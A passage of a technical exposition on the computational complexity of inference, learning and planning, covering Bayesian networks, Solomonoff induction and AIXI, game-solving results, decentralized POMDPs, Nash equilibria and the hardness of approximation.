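The denominator, P(e), is the probability of getting that evidence at all. Computing it requires adding up the probabilities of all the ways the evidence could have come about.

Take the network for the robot's camera, and suppose there is a delivery on half of all days. Pallets block the aisle 80% of the time after a delivery and 20% of the time otherwise. The lens is dirty a quarter of the time. With a clean lens the camera is right 90% of the time, and with a dirty one it does no better than a coin flip. (Overall, pallets still block the aisle half the time and the camera is still right 80% of the time.)

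The camera now reads "blocked", and we want the probability that there was a delivery. Three facts remain unobserved (delivery, pallets and lens), so the denominator is a sum of 2^3 = 8 products, one for each combination. The eight products add up to 0.50, and the four that include a delivery add up to 0.34, so the probability of a delivery is 0.34/0.50 = 68%.

Each product is easy to compute, because it multiplies one entry from each table in the network, but with n unobserved yes/no facts there are 2^n products to sum. With a hundred such facts, a machine that adds a billion products a second would need about 40 trillion years.

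But the robot can average over the lens once, find that the camera is right 80% of the time, and leave the lens out of all later calculations. For networks with certain shapes, rearranging the sum like this removes nearly all the computation.

### Turning a formula into a network

No such shortcut works for every network unless P = NP. Cooper (1990), in *The computational complexity of probabilistic inference using Bayesian belief networks*, proved that exact inference is NP-hard. As Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains, the proof works because a Bayesian network can encode satisfiability, the standard NP-complete problem. Park and Darwiche (2011), in *Complexity Results and Approximation Strategies for MAP Explanations*, give a clean version of the encoding:

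1. Each variable in the formula becomes a fair coin flip, a node that is true with probability 1/2 and has no parents.
2. Each "not", "or" and "and" becomes a node whose parents are the parts that it joins. Its table contains only 0s and 1s and simply reproduces the operator's truth table.
3. The node for the outermost operator is then true exactly when the whole formula is true.

The translation is fast because no operator joins more than two parts, so no table needs more than four rows. (A single "and" node with 100 clauses as its parents would need 2^100 rows, which is why the clauses have to be joined two at a time.)

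The formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)" has three variables, each set by a coin, so there are eight equally likely outcomes. If x is true, z must be true and y can be either, which gives two solutions. If x is false, y must be true and z can be either, which gives two more. Four of the eight outcomes satisfy the formula, so the final node is true with probability 1/2.

Both clauses depend on x, so multiplying their individual probabilities, 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16, gives the wrong probability that both are true. The hard part is keeping track of these dependencies in a formula with hundreds of clauses that share variables in a tangled way.

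Adding the clause "not y" to the example leaves one solution and lowers the probability to 1/8. Adding "not z" as well leaves no solutions and lowers the probability to 0. The final node has a positive probability exactly when the formula can be satisfied, so anyone who could always compute that probability quickly could also solve satisfiability quickly.

This example had no evidence, but we can add some by flipping one more fair coin. Let p be the probability that the formula comes true, and suppose an observer learns only that the formula came true or the extra coin landed heads (or both). The probability that the extra coin landed heads is now 1/(1 + p), which is 2/3 for the original formula. If the formula has no solutions, the extra coin must have landed heads, and the probability is exactly 1. The exact posterior is therefore enough to determine whether the formula has a solution.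 For a large formula with few solutions, the posterior is so close to 1 that telling them apart takes high precision, but Dagum and Luby later proved that the problem remains hard in general even when an approximate answer is enough.

### Inference as counting

The final node's probability is the number of solutions divided by 2^n, so computing it exactly also counts the solutions. This makes exact inference at least as hard as every problem in #P, the class of counting problems. Roth proved this in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), which also shows how to translate inference in belief networks back into counting. Park and Darwiche give the corresponding result for yes-or-no questions, which is that deciding whether the probability of some evidence exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete.

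Counting a formula's solutions can be hard even when finding one is trivial. If a formula contains no "not", setting every variable to true satisfies it. This works for "(x or y) and (y or z)", but one has to go through the cases to find that the formula has five solutions. Roth showed that counting the solutions remains intractable for formulas of this kind. So inference can be hard even when it is easy to tell whether an event is possible.

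Counting is probably harder than anything in NP. Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time machine that can get the answer to any PP question in one step could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy. So if PP were equal to NP, the hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which few complexity theorists expect. But inference needs only polynomial memory, since the terms can be added one at a time, keeping only the running total. It is therefore no harder than finding the best policy for a POMDP with a fixed horizon, which is PSPACE-complete.

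Some inference problems also seem to be hard on average. Cryptographers assume that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert on typical inputs. Suppose a computer picks a random string, applies such a function and publishes the output. This process is easy to simulate. But given the output, it is hard even to sample from the conditional distribution of the original string, as Ackerman, Freer and Roy note in their review of earlier work in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (2010). The existence of one-way functions is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but most of modern cryptography depends on it.

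### Which explanation is most probable?

An agent might not need the probability of any particular event. Suppose the warehouse robot breaks down, and a technician just wants to know the most likely explanation. There are two ways to understand this request, and their complexity differs:

| What the technician wants | Complexity as a yes-or-no question | Where the work lies |
|---|---|---|
| The probability of one event | PP-complete | Adding up many cases |
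| The most probable values of all unobserved facts | NP-complete | Searching through many candidates |
| The most probable values of some chosen facts | NP^PP-complete | Searching, with a long sum to check each candidate |

A full explanation assigns a value to everything that the technician hasn't observed. Its probability is easy to check by multiplying one entry from each table. Finding the most probable explanation is still NP-hard, as Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994). The formula network shows why. When the evidence is that the final node is true, each assignment to the coins has a joint probability with the evidence of 1/2^n if it satisfies the formula and 0 if it doesn't. Finding the most probable assignment therefore finds a solution to the formula.

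But the technician probably cares about which parts are broken, not every voltage in the machine. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the pump has failed, which can happen in only one way, and a 60% chance that the valve has failed, which can happen in three equally likely ways. The most probable full explanation is the pump failure, at 40%, since each kind of valve failure has only a 20% chance, but the technician should still say that the valve has probably failed.

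The technician also cannot simply judge each part separately. If exactly one of three parts is broken and all three are equally suspect, each part is probably working, but they cannot all be working. Park and Darwiche make both points about diagnosis in general.

To find the most probable combination of chosen facts, one has to search through the combinations and, for each of them, sum over everything else. Park and Darwiche proved that this problem is NP^PP-complete, the same class as finding a short plan that probably succeeds. Their proof starts from the question of whether one can set the first k variables of a formula so that most settings of the remaining variables satisfy it. Suppose we can set only y in the formula "(x or y) and (not x or z)". With y true, three of the four settings of x and z satisfy the formula, so the answer is yes. In the network that encodes this formula, "y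 is true and the formula is true" has a probability of 3/8, above the threshold of 1/2^(k+1) = 1/4.

The problem remains NP^PP-complete even with no evidence and with every probability in the network arbitrarily close to 1/2. Asking about very few facts makes it easier. A technician who asks about ten parts has only 1,024 combinations to compare, and each requires one ordinary probability calculation. But if the number of chosen facts grows like any fixed power of n, even n^0.01, the problem is NP^PP-complete again. The proof adds irrelevant facts to a hard instance until the chosen ones are a small enough fraction of the total. A technician who wants a ranked list faces a still harder problem, since *Finding dissimilar explanations in Bayesian networks* (2018) reports that finding the m-th best explanation is complete for a class that puts one PP computation inside another.

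According to this theory, full explanations take the least computation to find, but an expected-utility maximizer can't rely on them. After one "clear" reading, the most probable explanation was that the aisle was clear, but the robot's best move was still to go round.

### When the evidence is a real number

A conditional probability over finitely many possibilities can be computed exactly, though it may take impractically long. When the evidence is a continuous measurement, there may be no algorithm for computing it. A temperature of exactly 21.7304… degrees, with infinitely many digits, typically has probability zero, so the ratio in Bayes' rule becomes 0/0. Mathematicians have other definitions of conditional probability for such cases, but these don't give a general method for calculating it.

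Ackerman and colleagues asked whether one program could do the calculation for every computable distribution, meaning every distribution from which a computer with random bits can draw samples to any desired accuracy. They proved that it couldn't, by constructing a single distribution that is easy to sample and whose conditional probabilities would solve the halting problem. It works like this:

1. Number all computer programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and pick one at random. Program 0 has probability 4/5, and each later program is a fifth as likely as the one before.
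2. Run the chosen program, and after each step write down one binary digit of a number X between 0 and 1.
3. Make every digit a fair coin flip, with one exception. If the program halts, the digit for that step is 0 with probability 2/3.

Anyone can sample X to any number of digits without knowing whether the program will halt, because each digit requires only one more step of the program.

Now suppose that someone observes X and wants to infer which program produced it. Relative to fair coin flips, a program that never halts makes the observed X neither more nor less likely, which is a factor of 1. A program that halts has a factor of 4/3 or 2/3, depending on whether the digit at its halting step is a 0 or a 1. The denominator in Bayes' rule adds up these factors, each weighted by the probability of its program. Multiplied by 15/4, it becomes

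a₀ + a₁/5 + a₂/25 + a₃/125 + …,

where aₙ is 3 if program n never halts, and 2 or 4 if it does. This is a number in base 5 whose digits reveal which programs halt.

A good approximation of the total is enough to read off the digits. The terms after a₀ add up to between 0.5 and 1, so the total is between 3.5 and 4 if program 0 never halts, and otherwise either at most 3 or at least 4.5. Knowing the total to within 0.2 would show whether program 0 halts, and greater accuracy would show the same for later programs. For a program whose behaviour is known, we can calculate the numerator in Bayes' rule and divide it by the posterior to get the total. An algorithm that could compute these posteriors to any requested accuracy would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

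Ackerman and colleagues prove that no algorithm can succeed on any set of readings whose total probability is above 5/6, so the problem isn't limited to a few rare readings. They also build a second version of the distribution with smooth densities instead of abrupt jumps, and its conditional probabilities are uncomputable too.

A finite approximation to a joint distribution does not constrain what can be inferred from one exact reading. If an exact reading x has probability zero, moving one billionth of the total probability onto x, paired with some hypothesis h, barely changes the distribution. But anyone who observes exactly x should then be certain of h, because x now occurs only with h.

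Ackerman and colleagues show that the conditional distribution becomes computable if the measurement has an independent random error with a bounded, computable density. In the example with the programs, a program that halts at step 20 makes X slightly more likely in some strips of the line than in others. The strips are about half a millionth wide, and an error of a thousandth blurs them almost completely, so an algorithm can reach a given accuracy by running the programs for a limited number of steps. However, no algorithm can tell in general how small the noise must be for the noisy answer to come within a given distance of the noiseless one. Conditioning is also computable when the evidence takes discrete values with positive probability.

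Real sensors are noisy and report finitely many digits, so uncomputable conditioning is probably no obstacle to a physical agent with a sensible model of its sensors. It does limit general-purpose inference software. Even a computable answer can require far too much computation, and the counting results apply fully to discrete evidence.

### Learning without a model

The agents so far have all started with a correct model. A learner without one has to spread its belief over many models, and in 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed including every computable one. In his scheme, the prior probability M(x) of a sequence of observations x is the probability that a universal computer, given random bits as its program, outputs something that begins with x. A program of L bits contributes 2^−L, so shorter programs count for more. To get the probability that the next bit is 1, the learner divides M(x followed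 by 1) by M(x).

The scheme is now called Solomonoff induction. If a computable process generates the data, and a predictor that knows the process makes E errors, Solomonoff's learner is guaranteed to make at most E errors plus a term that grows like the square root of E. But the scheme is uncomputable, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far from computable it is.

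One can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^−L whenever an L-bit program finishes writing x. The total never decreases, but nobody can tell how far below M(x) it is, because a program that has run for years without writing x may still do so. A prediction is a ratio of two such totals, so its estimate can fall as well as rise. Predictions are still limit computable, which means that some procedure produces successive estimates that converge on the right answer. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes this as approximation to "arbitrary but unknown precision", whereas for an ordinary computable number one can choose the precision in advance.

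No algorithm can compute M's predictions. If one could, we could write a program that computes the prediction for each next bit and outputs the less likely one. Every bit it outputs would have a predicted probability of at most 1/2, so M would give the first t bits a probability of at most 2^−t. But the sequence comes from a program of some fixed length L, so M must give those bits a probability of at least 2^−L, however large t is. These bounds contradict each other when t is greater than L.

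For any computable predictor, the same trick gives a computable sequence on which the predictor does no better than guessing. A learner that considers only programs of up to 100 bits, each with a time limit, is computable. But it has to run about 10^30 programs, and it will miss every pattern that needs a longer one.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, turned Solomonoff's learner into an agent called AIXI, which chooses actions to maximize its expected reward over all the environments it considers possible. He argued that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but said its major drawback is that it is uncomputable. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses AIXI as the upper bound on a universal measure of intelligence, and notes that neither the agent nor the measure is computable.

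Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal computer is used to define it. Their proof uses an environment that gives no reward as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step after the agent first deviates. If AIXI were computable, this environment would be too, so AIXI would give it some positive weight w. Following its own policy, AIXI would receive no reward and learn to expect none. But it would always value deviating at w or more, because this environment fits everything it has seen. Once the reward it expected from its own policy fell below w, AIXI would have to deviate from that policy, which is a contradiction.

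Under Hutter's original definition, with an infinite horizon, AIXI isn't even limit computable, at least for some choices of the universal computer. One obstacle is that no finite computation can confirm that two actions have exactly the same value. An agent that accepts any action within some small ε of the best avoids this problem. The other obstacle is that the original definition counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another gives 0.01 and then nothing happens for eternity. The original AIXI chooses the second action. Leike and Hutter count all rewards, and with both changes they get a version of AIXI that is limit computable.

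Leike and Hutter regard limit computability as the minimum standard for an ideal agent, since anything beyond it can't guide practical work. The standard is low, because even the halting problem meets it. One can answer "never halts" and change the answer if the program stops. The answer is eventually right for every program, but if a program runs forever, nobody may ever know that the answer is right. Leike and Hutter show that for some universal computers, even their improved, approximate version of AIXI is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem.

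Most of this difficulty comes from having to learn the environment. If the agent knew the environment, and it was computable and certain never to end, a computer could find actions within ε of the best, much as it can for POMDPs with discounted rewards.

AIXI's set of hypotheses is enormous, but it includes only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour doesn't meet that condition. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that a world containing other AIXI agents lies outside the set, so AIXI's predictions about it aren't guaranteed to converge to the truth.

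## How hard are games and problems shared by several agents?

A planner can treat a noisy camera or a blocked aisle as chance, with fixed probabilities, but it can't treat another planning agent this way. The other agent may be an opponent who wants the opposite outcome, as in chess, or a teammate who wants the same outcome but may see different things. Complexity theorists have studied both cases, and many games are at least as hard as planning by a single agent.

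### Searching a game tree

A game tree starts from the current position and branches for every legal move, then for every reply, and so on until the game ends. The minimax method works backwards through this tree to value each position. A position is worth as much as the best move from it if it is our turn, or the move that is worst for us if it is the opponent's.

A game with b moves per turn that lasts d turns has b^d lines of play. Chess has about 35 moves per turn, so a game of 80 turns (40 by each side) gives 35^80, or about 10^123. According to The Spectator's *its a knockout*, the mathematician Claude Shannon got a similar figure in 1949. He allowed about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves, which gives 10^120 games, and concluded that solving chess by brute force was infeasible.

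Minimax doesn't need to look at every line. Suppose we have found that move A guarantees us 3 points, and we start examining move B. If the opponent's first reply to B holds us to 2 points, B is worse than A whatever the other replies do, and we can skip them. This is alpha-beta pruning. It saves the most when the search happens to try the best move first at every turn, and then it examines

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

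final positions. The exponent halves because, to prove that we can get at least some score, we need one good move for ourselves at each turn but have to check all the opponent's replies. The second term comes from proving in the same way that the opponent can hold us to that score.

For 80 turns of chess this comes to about 10^62. The saving is enormous, but the number of positions still grows exponentially with the number of turns. A machine that examines a billion final positions a second could search 8 turns ahead in an hour without pruning, and 15 with perfect pruning. Pruning saves nothing with the worst move ordering, but *Analysis of Alpha-Beta Pruning* reports that real chess programs order their moves almost perfectly, so better ordering can't help much more.

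### A huge tree can belong to an easy game

In Nim, two players take turns removing tokens from heaps. A player may take any number of tokens from one heap, and whoever takes the last token wins. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, we can find the winning move by writing the sizes in binary:

011
100
101

The middle column has an odd number of 1s, and the other two have an even number. We can make every column even by taking two tokens from the first heap, which leaves it at 001. Any move the opponent then makes turns at least one column odd, and we can always reply with a move that makes every column even again. Every column is also even when the table is empty, so the player who keeps doing this takes the last token.

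Nim with ten heaps of a million tokens has about 10^60 possible positions, compared with 10^43 for chess according to Discover Magazine's *Computer Scientist Solves The Game of Othello*. Yet anyone can find a winning Nim move by hand, if there is one, by writing the heap sizes as ten 20-digit binary numbers. Fraenkel (2006) uses Nim to refute the common explanation that chess is hard because it has so many possible moves.

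Another exception, besides Nim, is a game that John Conway proposed, in which players move tokens along the arrows of a network and two tokens that land on the same point disappear. The game has 2^n positions on a network with n points, but *Scenic Trails Ascending from Sea-Level Nim to Alpine Chess* (Fraenkel, 1996) describes a strategy that takes only about n^6 steps to compute.

Proving which player can win a game can also be much easier than finding the winning moves. In Hex, players take turns filling cells, each trying to connect two opposite sides of the board, and there are no draws. John Nash proved that the first player can always win from an empty board. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first player could make an arbitrary move and then follow that strategy, since an extra filled cell never hurts the player who has it. Both players would then win, which is impossible.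 The proof gives no winning moves, and Demaine and Hearn, in *Playing Games with Algorithms*, note that nobody had found a polynomial-time winning strategy.

### Boards of any size

Theorists prove that a game is hard by generalizing it to boards of any size. In 1981 Fraenkel and Lichtenstein proved that chess on an n × n board, with one king per side and more of the other pieces as n increases, is EXPTIME-complete. Robson proved the same for Go under Japanese rules in 1983. Therefore, no polynomial-time algorithm can determine the winner from every position in either generalized game, whether or not P = NP.

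The source of the difficulty is easiest to see in an artificial game, which *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) traces to Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer. The game is about a computation that runs for exponentially many steps:

1. The first player claims that a certain memory cell holds "yes" at the end.
2. To support this, the player states what that cell and its two neighbours held one step earlier. These contents have to produce the claimed result under the machine's rules.
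3. The opponent picks one of the three statements, and the first player has to support it in the same way.
4. When they get back to the start of the computation, the input shows whether the last statement is true.

If the original claim is true, the first player wins by always telling the truth. If it is false, at least one of the three supporting statements is false each time, and the opponent wins by picking a false one. A position in this game is a time, a cell and a symbol, which takes little space to write down. But finding the winner means finding the result of an exponentially long computation. *Fundamentals of Computing* translates the game into "Linear Chess", in which two armies fill a single row and fight only where they meet, and shows that even this takes exponential time to solve.

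The complexity of a real board game depends heavily on what stops it from going on forever, as Bläser and Czerner (2026), in *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History is Complete*, explain:

| Game on an n × n board | What limits its length | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, Othello | The board fills up | PSPACE-complete |
| Chess, checkers | A draw after polynomially many moves without progress | PSPACE-complete |
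| Chess, checkers | Nothing | EXPTIME-complete |
| Chess, checkers | No position may occur twice | EXPSPACE-complete |
| Go, Chinese rules | No position may occur twice | Open |

A ban on repetition guarantees that the game ends, but it makes the winner harder to determine, because whether a move is legal depends on the whole history. Robson asked in 1984 whether Go under Chinese rules is also EXPSPACE-complete. Bläser and Czerner have proved that it is when the instance includes a compact circuit that recognizes all earlier positions. The question is still open when the instance gives only the current position.

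### What this leaves open about the real board

These theorems describe how the required computation grows with board size, so none of them proves that chess on a fixed 8 × 8 board is hard. Demaine and Hearn note that a computer can in theory play 8 × 8 checkers perfectly in constant time.

The theorems differ from the real game in two further ways. Tournament chess has a draw rule for fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and n × n chess with such a rule is PSPACE-complete, which makes it intractable only if P ≠ PSPACE. The theorems also concern arbitrary positions, and Fraenkel and Lichtenstein admitted that players would probably have trouble reaching theirs from any reasonable start. Demaine and Hearn list the outcome of n × n checkers from a natural starting position as an open problem.

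Fraenkel (2006) still takes the EXPTIME result as evidence that ordinary chess has no easy strategy. This is a reasonable guess, since a simple rule for 8 × 8 chess would probably generalize to larger boards, and no rule that worked on all of them could be fast. Settling the question would require analyzing the 8 × 8 board itself.

Researchers have solved several games. A game is weakly solved when we know the result of perfect play from the starting position and have a practical way to achieve it. It is strongly solved when we know the result from every position that can arise.

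Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions. Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved it in 2007, showing that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game to build a database of every position with ten or fewer pieces, then searched forwards from the start until the lines of play needed for the proof reached the database.

Takizawa (2023) announced in *Othello is Solved* that Othello is also a draw when both sides play perfectly. The game has about 10^28 positions. Takizawa listed the 2,958,551 positions with 50 empty squares, treating mirror images as the same, and used a strong program called Edax to estimate the outcome of each. He then chose 2,587 of them whose estimates, if correct, would prove the draw. To check these, he had Edax solve about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares. Edax searched 1.5 × 10^18 positions in all, roughly one for every 6.6 billion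 in the game. At the speed he reports, a single 3 GHz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years, so he used a supercomputer.

The blog Computational Complexity (2023) cautioned that nobody had yet refereed or independently verified this result. Delorme, who wrote the program Edax, examined and approved Takizawa's changes to it, which is a useful check but not a replication (*Othello is solved (weakly)*, 2023). *Strongly Solving 2048 4x3* (2025) lists Othello as weakly solved, and chess and Go as unsolved.

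Takizawa's program never loses, but it may not take advantage of an opponent's mistakes. He proposed an intermediate standard that requires a program to do so, and *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) reports a solution for Othello on a 6 × 6 board that meets it.

Two people independently solved Connect Four in 1988, but a table giving the result of every position on the standard 7 × 6 board seemed infeasible. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 ConnectFour on Consumer Grade Hardware*, produced one in 47 hours on a single processor core. The table covers about 4.5 trillion positions in 89.6 GB, or about a sixth of a bit per position. It is this small because it stores sets of similar positions together as decision diagrams. Earlier researchers had proved that such diagrams grow exponentially with board size under a natural encoding of positions. Their last published estimate for the 7 × 6 board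 was 93 days on a larger machine. Böck used a more compact encoding and made the program more efficient.

Specialized knowledge can help even more. Hex on a 7 × 7 board has about 10^22 positions, but according to *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026), a solver that detects guaranteed connections and useless cells finds the exact value of most positions in under a minute each, on average.

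Takizawa thinks chess may be next, though perhaps only after theoretical breakthroughs. (Programs already play it far better than any human without having solved it, so good play doesn't require optimal play.)

### Partners who see different things

Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning is, in general, NEXP-complete even for two cooperating agents when each sees only part of the situation. Their model, the decentralized POMDP, is an ordinary POMDP except that each agent must choose its actions from its own observations alone, while both share one reward.

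Suppose two warehouse robots each see a light that is red or green with equal probability, and each must go left or right without communicating. They score a point if they go the same way, except that when both lights are red they must go different ways. A single controller that saw both lights would score every time. The separate robots can score at most 75% of the time, which they achieve by always going left. To score in all three cases with a green light, both robots would have to go in the same direction whatever color each saw, so they would fail when both lights were red.

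Each of the four cases is trivial by itself. But a robot that sees red has to choose one action for two cases, since it doesn't know what its partner sees. Changing that action to fix one case can spoil the other.

A single agent's planner doesn't have this problem, because once it has computed the belief state after some history, it can choose the best continuation without considering what it would have done after a different history. Tree search for the single robot therefore never had to compare whole policies. With two robots, the best action after one history depends on what the partner would do after every history it might have had, and the partner's best choices depend on the first robot's. In general the planner has to choose both policies together, and with ten decisions each there are about 10^976 pairs of policies.

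The problem is in NEXP because an exponential-time machine can write down a proposed pair of policies and check its value. Bernstein and colleagues prove it is NEXP-hard by reducing the floor-tiling problem, which is NEXP-complete, to it. In their construction, each agent sees one of two randomly chosen places on the floor and must name the tile that goes there, without communicating with the other. The agents lose points if they name different tiles for the same place, or tiles that can't touch for adjacent places. They can be sure of losing no points only if they have agreed in advance on a valid tiling of the whole floor.

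Allen (2015) points out in *Complexity of Self-Preserving, Team-Based Competition in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that the proof would fail if either agent knew both places, because the agents could then make up a matching pair of tiles on the spot, even if no valid tiling existed.

The POMDP also has to stay small, and the floor has far too many places to list as states. The process therefore reveals each place one binary digit at a time and discards nearly all the digits. Later the agents must repeat the places back, and the process checks a digit it kept without revealing which one. This lets it compare the two places without storing them.

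Bernstein and colleagues' result holds even when the two agents' observations would together reveal the exact state, and when the number of steps is smaller than the number of states. Unlike the PSPACE result for a single agent, it puts the problem outside P without any unproven assumption. If EXPTIME ≠ NEXP, as theorists believe, even exponential time is not enough in the worst case.

Communication can remove the extra difficulty. If the robots could share every observation instantly and without penalty, they could act as a single agent controlling two bodies. Allen also reports that the problem drops to NP-complete when the agents share a reward but otherwise act almost independently, though it remains NEXP-hard under many other restrictions.

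Planning becomes harder still when teams compete. Goldsmith and Mundhenk proved that it is NEXP^NP-complete to decide whether a team of at least two agents has policies that give each member a positive expected reward whatever the opposing team does. NEXP^NP is the class of problems that a NEXP computation can solve if it can also get the answer to any NP problem in one step. Allen finds the same complexity for teams of any size when the first team needs to do well only against opponents who also expect to gain.

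### Computing an equilibrium

When agents have different interests, each agent's best strategy depends on what the others will do. The standard solution in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Strategies may be random. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, for example, each player chooses each option with probability one third.

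Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium, so the hard part is finding one. In a two-player game, once we know the set of actions each player uses with nonzero probability, a computer can quickly find the probabilities by solving linear equations and inequalities. But if each player has 50 actions, there are about 10^30 combinations of these sets to try.

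In 2006 Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with several players, and Chen and Deng soon proved the same for two. With three or more players, the exact probabilities can be irrational, so the task is to approximate an equilibrium to a requested precision. PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce to finding another end of a path in a huge, compactly described network, given one end. Each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, so a path with a start must also have an end, but following it may take exponentially many steps.

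Most theorists believe that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithm. The evidence is weaker than for NP-complete problems, since P = NP would make PPAD easy but an easy PPAD wouldn't imply P = NP. There is also an important exception. In a two-player game where one player's gain is always the other's loss, linear programming finds an equilibrium in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. (For chess, that table would have a row for every complete strategy, so this doesn't help.)

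An agent that already knows its opponents' strategies can choose its best action without computing an equilibrium. In a two-player game with a payoff table, it can work out the average payoff of each of its actions and pick the highest. The hardness of finding an equilibrium matters when an agent is supposed to predict the others by assuming that everyone is perfectly rational. Probably no feasible agent can always compute that prediction. Even an agent that did might be wrong about the others, because many games have several equilibria and the other players may play a different one.

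## Does accepting a good-enough answer make the problem easy?

Most of the theorems so far concern exact answers, and a practical agent rarely needs one. The warehouse robot gained only 0.7 points by planning optimally instead of always going round. If a fast method could always get within a point of the best plan, or estimate any probability to the nearest percent, it would hardly matter that exact optimization is intractable. Whether such a method exists depends on the problem and on what counts as close.

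### What counts as close

An additive guarantee means the answer is within a fixed amount of the correct one, such as 0.01 for a probability. A relative guarantee means it is within a fixed factor, such as at least 90% of the best possible score. Methods that use random numbers usually offer a probable guarantee, meaning the answer is close in one of these two senses with a probability of, say, 99%.

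An additive guarantee means little unless the scale is fixed. If a method always found a policy within 5 points of the best, we could multiply every reward by 1,000 before running it, and the policy would be within 0.005 points of the best on the original scale. Lusena and colleagues use this rescaling to show that, when rewards are non-negative and have no preset upper limit, a fast planning method with any fixed additive guarantee would give fast methods with arbitrarily tight relative guarantees. Probabilities have a fixed scale, so additive and relative guarantees on them can differ greatly.

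Some NP-hard problems are easy to approximate. Suppose a traveller wants to pack the most valuable set of items into a suitcase with a weight limit, and each item fits by itself. Finding the best set is NP-hard. But the traveller can pack the items in order of value per kilogram until one doesn't fit, then take either that load or the single most valuable item, whichever is worth more. The load plus the item that didn't fit is worth at least as much as the best set, so the traveller gets at least half the best value. Slower polynomial-time methods get within 1% of the best value, or within any other fixed percentage.

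Accepting a good-enough answer does not make the wedding seating problem easy. Suppose 100 guests sit round one table, and each pair of neighbours adds a penalty of 1 if they get on and 1,000 if they are enemies. A seating that keeps all enemies apart has a total penalty of 100, and any other has at least 1,099. A method that always got within a factor of ten of the lowest total would therefore find a seating with no enemies side by side whenever one exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete. The same argument applies to larger factors if the penalty for enemies is raised.

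### Approximate plans

Planning for a POMDP is still hard when a good-enough answer is acceptable, but the 1987 reduction doesn't prove this. In that reduction, a false formula gives the agent a positive expected cost, but the cost can be tiny. Take the formula "for every y₁, …, y₂₀" with the single clause "(y₁ or y₂ or … or y₂₀)". It is false only because twenty coin flips might all come up false, so the expected cost is 1/2^20, or about one in a million. An agent that only needs to be within 0.01 of the best expected cost doesn't have to determine whether this formula is true.

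In *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) point out that when rewards are between 0 and 1, the 1987 theorem proves hardness only for exponentially small errors. They credit three later papers, including the one by Lusena and colleagues, with extending the hardness to errors of constant size.

The extension widens the gap between success and failure. Suppose first that the agent gets no observations and sets every variable itself. If a formula with m clauses has no solution, every setting leaves at least one clause false, so the agent fails with probability at least 1/m. Lusena and colleagues chain m² copies of this problem and give a reward of 1 only if the agent gets through all of them. If the formula has a solution, the agent can repeat it in every copy and is certain of the reward. If not, it gets through with probability at most (1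 − 1/m)^(m²), which is less than e^(−m). With ten clauses, and so a hundred copies, this bound is about 0.00003. A fast method that guaranteed even 1% of the best value could tell these cases apart, so none exists unless P = NP.

Chaining isn't enough when coin flips set some of the variables, because a false formula may then fail only once in 2^20 attempts, and it would take about 2^20 copies to make failure likely. Lusena and colleagues instead use Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem about interactive proofs, in which a prover tries to convince a checker who asks random questions. Shamir showed that every PSPACE problem has such a proof, with a fast checker that accepts true claims and almost always catches false ones, however clever the prover is. In the resulting POMDP, the agent acts as the prover and the questions are random events, so the best policy succeeds either almost always or almost never.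 No polynomial-time method can therefore estimate the best value to within a constant factor unless P = PSPACE.

This theorem is about estimating the value of the best policy, because the policy itself may be too long to write down. Golowich and colleagues prove that the same is true of near-optimal policies. Unless certain complexity classes coincide, some POMDPs have no approximately optimal policy with a description of even quasipolynomial length, so unlimited preparation doesn't help an agent that only wants to do nearly as well as possible. (The same paper gives a faster planning method for agents whose observations are informative enough.)

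Lusena and colleagues show that, for MDPs with compact descriptions, finding a policy whose value is within a fixed amount of the best is EXPTIME-hard. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm without relying on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP. Lusena and colleagues also stress that fast methods may still come close to the best on many instances.

### Estimating a probability by simulation

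Simulation works very well for some probabilities. To estimate how often the robot's camera reads "blocked", we can flip a coin for the delivery, draw the pallets and the lens from their tables, draw the reading, and repeat. With 50,000 runs, the share of "blocked" readings is within 0.01 of the true probability at least 95% of the time. The number of runs needed for this accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the network.

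We can quickly estimate the share of variable settings that satisfy a formula to within 0.01, even though computing the exact share is as hard as anything in #P. But guaranteeing an estimate within a factor of two, or even a million, is at least as hard as solving satisfiability, because the estimate would have to be 0 exactly when the formula has no solutions.

An agent that updates its beliefs needs conditional probabilities, which can be very slow to estimate by simulation. The obvious method is to run the simulation many times and discard every run that doesn't match the evidence. Suppose a doctor has ten independent findings about a patient, each with a probability of 10%. Only one run in 10 billion matches all ten, so collecting 50,000 matching runs takes about 5 × 10^14 runs, or 16 years at a million runs a second. Each additional finding increases the time needed.

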